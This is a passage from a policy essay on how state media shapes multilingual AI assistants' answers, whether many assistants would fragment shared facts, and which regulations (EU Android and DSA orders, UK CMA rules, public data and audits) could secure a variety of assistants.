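The last study compared 37 countries in which one language dominates. Models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was very free. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and this pro-government lean was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models had also memorised far more state-media phrases. Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, and it used official slogans such as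 "whole-process people's democracy" even in English.

The comparison between countries can't prove that censorship is the cause. Countries with a free press differ from the others in wealth, history and much else, and some governments that restrict the press may also be popular. The Llama experiment makes censorship a likely part of the explanation for China, but testing this for the other countries would take separate experiments.

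Small languages may be more exposed to state influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, and reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. China may not account for all of this, since the definition covers outlets that any government owns or heavily influences, and the United States has also funded Uyghur-language news. Either way, developers of a Uyghur assistant have little independent text to offset state media.

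Readers of the *People's Daily* know who publishes it. Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, says that language models "separate the message from the messenger", so an official line can reach users as the apparently neutral answer of a knowledgeable assistant.

These findings are a problem for premise 5, because ten independent companies that collected the same web pages could all give Chinese speakers a flattering account of Beijing. The findings also complicate the idea of cultural fit. A developer that made its model match Chinese text more closely would partly be moving it closer to the Party's views, and the model would score higher on a test that rewarded the match.

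### Local values as a pretext

Critics of sovereign AI can object that "local values" are often whatever the government wants people to think. China's rules are framed in terms of values, and the Emirati officials who reportedly hoped for a ChatGPT that followed the monarchy's line could have described that as cultural adaptation. A president also has far more power over a national laboratory that depends on the state for its chips and budget than over a foreign company in California.

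Defenders reply that a foreign company isn't accountable to the public either. Senegalese voters can't remove OpenAI's board, and a court in Dakar would struggle to make the company explain an answer. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, says the worst case would be one or a few bodies controlling the language models everyone uses, because they could choose which biases to correct and which to leave. Roper (2026), writing from South Africa in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, complains that people have only exchanged media owners for "AI technocrats", who have no interest in challenging the powerful.

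The reply is correct, but government control is the greater danger. A foreign company can mislead its users or cut them off. A government can do both and can also arrest people for what they asked, and it is usually harder for them to leave the country than to stop using a company's product.

A country needs more than a large number of assistants to keep both the state and foreign companies from controlling what everyone hears, as China shows. It has hundreds of registered services, and ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek compete fiercely for users, but all of them must follow the same content rules. The services can still differ somewhat, as the gap between refusal rates of 30% and 60% shows, but no company can let its assistant say what the regulator forbids.

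A better test is whether people can use at least one assistant that their government can't instruct and at least one that no foreign company can withdraw. Brazil meets the first condition and China meets the second. A foreign open-weight model run on domestic computers could help with both, though the government could still regulate whoever ran it. Even a country that met both conditions would still have part of the language problem. For example, a Chinese speaker in Kuala Lumpur who wanted a critical account of the Chinese government might do better to ask ChatGPT in English than in Chinese.

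### Whether many assistants would break up shared facts

Supporters of diversity also have to answer the worry that citizens can't argue about what their government should do unless they roughly agree on what has happened. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where Russian media stress who controls a territory and Ukrainian media stress whose it is under international law. Assistants that learned from one side or the other could disagree about which country a town is in without either making an obvious mistake.

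The philosopher Dan Williams has argued that language models are instead moving people towards agreement. His essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" appeared on his blog, Conspicuous Cognition, on 3 March 2026. John Burn-Murdoch made a similar case in the *Financial Times* later that month, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

In the passages Roper quotes, Williams calls social media a democratising technology because it let people bypass editors and experts. This gave more influence to popular ideas that elites had kept out, including "xenophobia, conspiracy theories, and quack science" in Western democracies. He calls language models a "technocratising force" because they move influence back towards expert opinion. He thinks the reason is commercial. Companies hope to make money by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and a partisan or badly informed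 model is a worse product and could get them sued. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts scientifically and explain them to a public that couldn't investigate everything for itself.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews gives a technical reason to expect the same result. Developers train their models on very similar collections of text, and a model behaves much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context. His example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. Many people on the American right said she had tried to run the agent over. Grok's answers to users of X contradicted that claim, and Matthews reports that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

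People do use assistants to settle arguments like this. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), a later study that reviews this work, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts in a sample of 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. Grok-3 did almost as well as a fact-checker by this measure, but the result weakens Williams's argument, because if experts disagree about two posts in five, there is often no expert consensus for a model to move people towards.

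The same research contains signs of division. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. *Fact-check?* adds that, in another study, Grok's replies often reached only small audiences. Corrections that few people see can do little to support a shared set of facts.

Williams's commercial argument also has the problem with competition described earlier, that customers don't punish a bias they can't see. The argument also doesn't apply to a government laboratory, which doesn't need to make a profit, or to an owner willing to lose money for political influence.

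The value of agreement also depends on what people agree on. Matthews himself gives the example of American television, which gave Americans a shared but slanted picture of the world. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing the news on one of three networks. The networks relied on official sources and kept to a narrow range of opinion. In 1961, CBS fired its correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South.

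Today's assistants aren't reliable enough for anyone to depend on their agreement. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 of them on ten false claims circulating online, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Newer models have come out since, and both tests exaggerate the error rate for ordinary questions because they concentrated on difficult subjects, but those subjects include elections, where shared facts matter most.

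The quarrel is partly about the wrong variable, because personalisation may threaten shared facts more than the number of makers does. Matthews's four models came from four competing companies and still agreed about the shooting, so people can have facts in common without a monopoly. A single company could also divide people. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* warns that an assistant that learns each user's tastes and values and repackages information to match would leave everyone in their own bubble. Matthews worries about flattery for the same reason.

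Both sides may also overestimate the influence of assistants. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to cause lasting, large-scale changes in opinion.

### Evidence that would decide

Researchers most need to find out whether assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose three assistants each get one factual question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand, so someone who compares their answers will nearly always see a disagreement when any of them is wrong. If they learned their errors from the same text, all three could give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, and their agreement would be misleading. Researchers could measure this by asking assistants from many makers checkable political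 questions in many languages, and repeating the test after elections, changes of owner and new laws. Shared errors would undermine the case for relying on a few similar models, but adding more assistants built from the same text wouldn't help either.

The worry about fragmentation needs to be tested on people. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use one assistant, several, or one that adapts heavily to its user, much as Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, but for a year instead of a month. If users of different assistants disagreed more about facts over time, the critics of diversity would have a strong case. If users became better informed and closer in their views whichever assistant they had, Williams would be right about the direction of the change, and there would be little reason to fear having many makers. The group with the adaptive assistant would show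 how much of any division came from personalisation.

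## Policy: what could secure a variety of assistants

Governments are already acting without waiting for such experiments. India is paying for models in its own languages, the European Union has ordered Google to open Android phones to rival assistants, and Britain has given publishers some control over how Google's AI uses their work. These measures have different aims. For example, recordings of Wolof speech improve access for Wolof speakers but do not stop one company from supplying everybody. The table shows what each kind of measure could do if it worked.

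| Instrument | Access | Fit | Dispersal of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public language data | A lot | Some | Little, since dominant firms can use it too |
| Public computing | Some | Some | Some, if several developers get it |
| Public-service assistant | A lot | A lot | Some, if people use it and ministers can't direct it |
| Government purchasing | Little | Some | Some, by keeping rivals in business |
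| Choice screens, portable histories, assistant neutrality | Little | Little | A lot, if people switch |
| Merger and ownership rules | None | None | A lot, but mainly when companies merge |
| Duties to show varied or local sources | None | Some | Little, though they limit how a company uses its power |
| Disclosure and audits | Some, by exposing gaps | Some, by exposing gaps | Little, though they make abuse easier to spot |

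### Paying for data, computing and a public assistant

A government can pay people to record, write and check material in a neglected language, and publish the results for any developer to use. India does this through Bhashini, a programme that collects speech and text in Indian languages, partly from volunteers. The money is wasted if the material is mostly translated from English. Training on such material may be why several Indian models learned so little about India. Good material will also improve ChatGPT, since any developer can use it. A government could forbid that use in the licence, but then speakers of the language might wait longer for a good assistant.

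Computing costs much more. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share goes to chips that start-ups and universities can rent at a subsidised price. In Europe, Küsters wants public investment in "EuroStack", an open AI ecosystem under European control. Such programmes can create a single national champion, as the concentration of Indian investment in Sarvam suggests.

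India mostly tries to create new suppliers, while the EU mostly restrains existing ones. The Indian approach does more to make assistants accessible and suited to local users, and it can produce something usable within a year or two. But it has left ChatGPT and Gemini with hundreds of millions of Indian users, and it gives those users no new rights against OpenAI or Google.

International texts support the Indian aim. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that encourages countries to preserve linguistic and cultural diversity in AI, and specifically mentions the training data of large language models. The statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 mentions both linguistic diversity and avoiding market concentration, but the United States and Britain did not sign it. Neither text sets a target or commits anyone to a budget for languages.

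Like a public broadcaster, a public-service assistant would have public funding and an independent board to run it. The publicly funded Apertus is a partial precedent. Generating the answers need not cost much. If five million people each asked five questions a day and the average answer were 500 tokens long, the assistant would generate 12.5 billion tokens a day. At the $3.48 per million tokens that DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro, that would cost about $43,500 a day, or $16 million a year. Reading the questions, searching the web and paying staff could multiply that several times, but many national broadcasters cost far more.

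It would be harder to attract the five million people and to keep ministers from interfering. A budget fixed for several years would help limit interference, because a minister couldn't cut it after the assistant gave an unwelcome answer. Attracting users depends on quality, and a public assistant built on an open-weight model would start some months behind the best assistants.

### Buying by governments

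Governments also buy assistants for schools, health services and tax offices, and can set conditions when they do. Dragomir suggests asking suppliers to name their sources, keep logs that auditors can check, and give citizens a way to get errors corrected. A large buyer's conditions can become the standard for the whole market, and the only cost is a somewhat higher price. Governments can also use such conditions to impose a political line, and critics fear that the American order against "woke AI" does this. A ministry that always buys from one domestic company replaces its old dependence with dependence on that company.

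### Opening phones to rival assistants

The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out that people generally carry only one phone, so a rival assistant needs access to that phone to reach them. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google has kept many of Android's most useful functions almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. Another company's assistant can answer questions in its own app, but users mostly can't start it with a spoken word or have it order food in another app.

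On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rivals, free of charge. It acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital companies as "gatekeepers". Google must open nearly all of the features by 1 August 2027, but has another year to let phones listen for several assistants' wake words at once. When Google adds a function to one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

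A second order requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data in January 2027, at a price set by a formula, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Chatbots that search the web are eligible to receive it. Google gathers this data at a scale no rival can match and uses it to improve its own results, so the order could help a small assistant find better pages.

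Most of the burden of both orders falls on Google, but it keeps some control. For five of the Android features, including those that let an assistant act inside other apps, Google may limit access to companies that meet certain privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this certification gives Google back discretion that the April draft had removed. The Commission's safeguards are the involvement of independent bodies and a four-week limit on each assessment.

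The Android order could also increase concentration, because the rival best placed to use it is ChatGPT, the market leader. If five percentage points of the worldwide audience moved from Gemini to ChatGPT, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from about 3,970 to 4,340. The order disperses power only if smaller assistants also gain from it.

The DMA could eventually bind OpenAI too. It already has a category for virtual assistants, but none of the 23 services listed in the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) belongs to it. In its *DMA Review*, the Commission promises to assess whether some AI services should be included in that category. ICLE, an American research centre, warns that a company can't become a gatekeeper through an AI product that fits none of the law's categories. Bonini's *Chatgpt e Roblox nel mirino dell'UE* (2026) reports that in July 2026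 the Commission called a designation of ChatGPT "possible". The Commission had not made one by early September.

### Helping people to switch

A choice screen asks someone with a new phone or browser to pick a service from a list, so that the maker's own product is no longer the default. The European Commission says that browsers and search engines such as Aloha, Ecosia and Qwant have gained users since the Digital Markets Act introduced these screens. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cites a consensus among researchers that choice screens alone have failed to change European markets (KGI 2026). Both may be right, since a small browser can double its users with little effect on Google's market share.

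The CMA (2025), Britain's competition authority, considered legally requiring choice screens for search, "potentially including AI Assistants". Its January 2026 proposal covers search services on Android phones and the Chrome browser, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. A screen for assistants would cost little, but most people would probably choose the name they already knew.

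People may also stay with an assistant because it has stored details such as their job, their allergies and their children's names. A right to move that history elsewhere would make leaving easier. Europeans can already transfer their Google search history, and around 40 developers have built services on data that users bring from gatekeepers. The DMA doesn't give ChatGPT's users the same right, because OpenAI isn't a gatekeeper. EU privacy law entitles them to a copy of the data they provided, though it may not be much use to another assistant. Portability also has a drawback for exposure diversity, because the new assistant would start with a record of what its user likes to hear.

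"Assistant neutrality" combines several of these ideas. It concerns how assistants reach people and show their sources, not whether their politics are balanced. Srinivasan, a postgraduate law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site, proposes four duties for the United States:

- Users could easily change which assistant a button or wake word calls, and no contract could reserve it for one company.
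- Assistants would disclose what an answer relied on, with links where feasible.
- Rival assistants could buy access to web indexes and important datasets on fair terms.
- Regulators would publish a few figures, such as how often answers name their sources.

An American court addressed part of this in 2025, when it restricted Google's exclusive contracts for its search engine and Gemini and ordered some data sharing, but it did not deal with how an assistant builds an answer. Srinivasan would use consumer protection law for that, without choice screens, which she finds confusing. The EU's Android order makes much of the first duty she proposes legally binding. She wants no rules about ranking or page design, so under her scheme a company could cite the same newspaper every time, as long as it showed the link.

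### Mergers and partnerships

The European Media Freedom Act requires each member state to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. Dragomir notes that the assessment must cover effects on public opinion and consider the online environment, so it could matter if an AI company bought a newspaper group. The rules apply to individual deals and give large assistants no special status. A merger review can't undo growth that comes from attracting users, which is mainly how OpenAI gained the world's largest audience for an assistant.

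Partnerships can make one company dependent on another without a change of owner. Under an agreement revised in April 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud supplier and may use OpenAI's models until 2032, while OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud. Dragomir proposes that regulators examine how such deals affect the range of sources people see, as well as prices. A stricter rule could bar one person from owning both a leading social network and a leading assistant, much as some countries limit joint ownership of newspapers and television stations. Such a rule would have prevented Musk from owning both X and Grok, but it would also stop an owner from using a social network's revenue to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

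### Which sources an answer shows

Britain has started to regulate AI answers, but only Google's. Google must rank search results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies this rule to the AI summaries above those results too. Since June 2026, Google must also give publishers effective control over whether its generative AI uses their search content, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* includes the Gemini assistant in its definition of generative AI services.

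Neither rule requires variety. A fair ranking could still put the same national newspaper first every time. Publishers' control over their content could even narrow the range of sources, as happened when some blocked Perplexity.

Britain's Media Act 2024 offers a model for a stronger duty. It makes public broadcasters easy to find on smart televisions, though Interface notes that it doesn't apply to AI answers. A similar rule could require an assistant to include a local outlet when someone in Leeds asks about the city council. But somebody would have to keep a list of qualifying outlets, and a government could use that list to favour its supporters. Interface prefers "nutrition labels", which would show what kinds of sources an answer uses and let people choose among them. Labels are safer, but they depend on people reading them, and few people click even on the links they get now.

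Paying publishers would help sustain the varied sources that assistants draw on. The CMA has put off the question of payment. A European antitrust case opened against Google in December 2025 might settle it, but could take up to five years. Dragomir also discusses a levy on commercial AI services to fund journalism. The levy could support small Frisian or Welsh outlets that no AI company would bother to negotiate with, but politicians might try to control the fund.

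### Disclosure, audits and ChatGPT's new status

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had that status before, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The figure in the title is OpenAI's own count of monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

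The duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to media pluralism, which the law names explicitly. It must also submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. AlgorithmWatch is already using that kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries harm pluralism by keeping readers away from news sites.

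Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the law now covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part that retrieves web pages but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If Stan is right, the audits might not cover slanted answers that ChatGPT writes without searching, such as advice about abortion. Gemini and Claude are not designated search engines, though Google Search's designation covers the summaries it displays.

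The AI Act applies more widely but requires less. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, regardless of how many users it has, so the Act covers the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Dragomir warns that nobody can judge the balance of languages or the range of sources from a high-level summary. He suggests adding those categories to the official template, which would cost companies little and would show, for instance, how much Odia text a model was trained on.

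### What Britain could measure now

Regulators can't tell whether any of these measures works unless they know what assistants show people. Dragomir's framework for finding this out divides the systems behind an automated answer into five layers and sorts the evidence about them into three tiers by how easily a regulator can observe it. Regulators can observe Tier 1 today, but Tier 2 is only partly visible and Tier 3 is mostly hidden until a law forces disclosure. Dragomir drew up plans for seven countries but has not collected the data. The table applies the framework to Britain.

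| Layer | What a regulator could find out | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which publishers have licences or block AI companies | 1 |
| | The full text a model learned from | 3 |
| Models | Which companies' models the main assistants and public services use | 2 |
| Compute | Which cloud companies those services depend on | 2 |
| Interfaces | Which assistants people use for news, and which outlets the answers cite | 1 |
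| Alignment | Companies' internal rules and training methods; their effects show only in repeated tests | 3 |

The earlier test of 100 British news questions, which researchers ran only once, is the obvious starting point. Dragomir's audit would ask every major assistant a standard set of questions at regular intervals and in each relevant language, on subjects such as elections, courts and local government. Auditors would note whether each answer named sources, whether any were local, and whether the answer contained mistakes or misleading omissions. A yearly confidential survey would ask publishers about licences, blocking and visits from assistants.

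This would require less than one full-time worker. If auditors put 200 questions to four assistants in both English and Welsh, four times a year, they would have 6,400 answers to check annually, which would take about 1,070 hours at ten minutes each. After two years, the audits would show whether Welsh answers relied on English sources, and whether Britain's rules on Google had changed what the company's AI cites.

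The audit uses standard questions, so it could miss answers that an assistant adapts to what it knows about the user. It is also designed for news and public affairs, so it wouldn't detect biased sentence completions in a writing assistant. Dragomir also fears that Britain will treat assistants as a matter of competition and innovation and give too little attention to pluralism.

### Objections and replies

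The most serious objection is that a state that tries to protect variety will end up meddling with speech. A regulator that can penalise a company for harming "pluralism" can also hint at which answers would please it. Dragomir accepts that governments could turn his framework against independent media by defining "trusted sources" in a partisan way. He asks for an independent body, published methods, a right of appeal and no state list of approved outlets. Independence is hard to guarantee even in Britain, where, as Interface notes, the government removed the CMA's chair and steered the authority towards supporting growth.

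The objection applies much more to some policies than to others. Neither an order to open Android nor a subsidy for Santali recordings that any developer can use dictates what an assistant says. But a duty to cite particular outlets comes close to editing the answer. A government that cares about free speech could therefore rely first on rules about who can reach users, and require disclosure about content without prescribing it.

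Critics of subsidy can point to the national models that almost nobody has chosen over ChatGPT. This objection is strongest against a public chatbot that copies what commercial ones already do well. It is weaker against funding for language data, which helps speakers whichever assistant they prefer, and against government purchasing, where a ministry pays for something its staff will use. Governments could also release money in stages and stop if too few people use what it funds.

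Regulation can protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because OpenAI can afford a department of lawyers and a start-up in Dakar can't. European law partly accounts for this. The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million users, the DMA binds only designated gatekeepers, and the AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation requirements. Payments to publishers are a greater danger to small developers. A flat fee that is trivial for Google could end a project like Apertus, whereas a levy set as a share of revenue would cost a free public model almost nothing.
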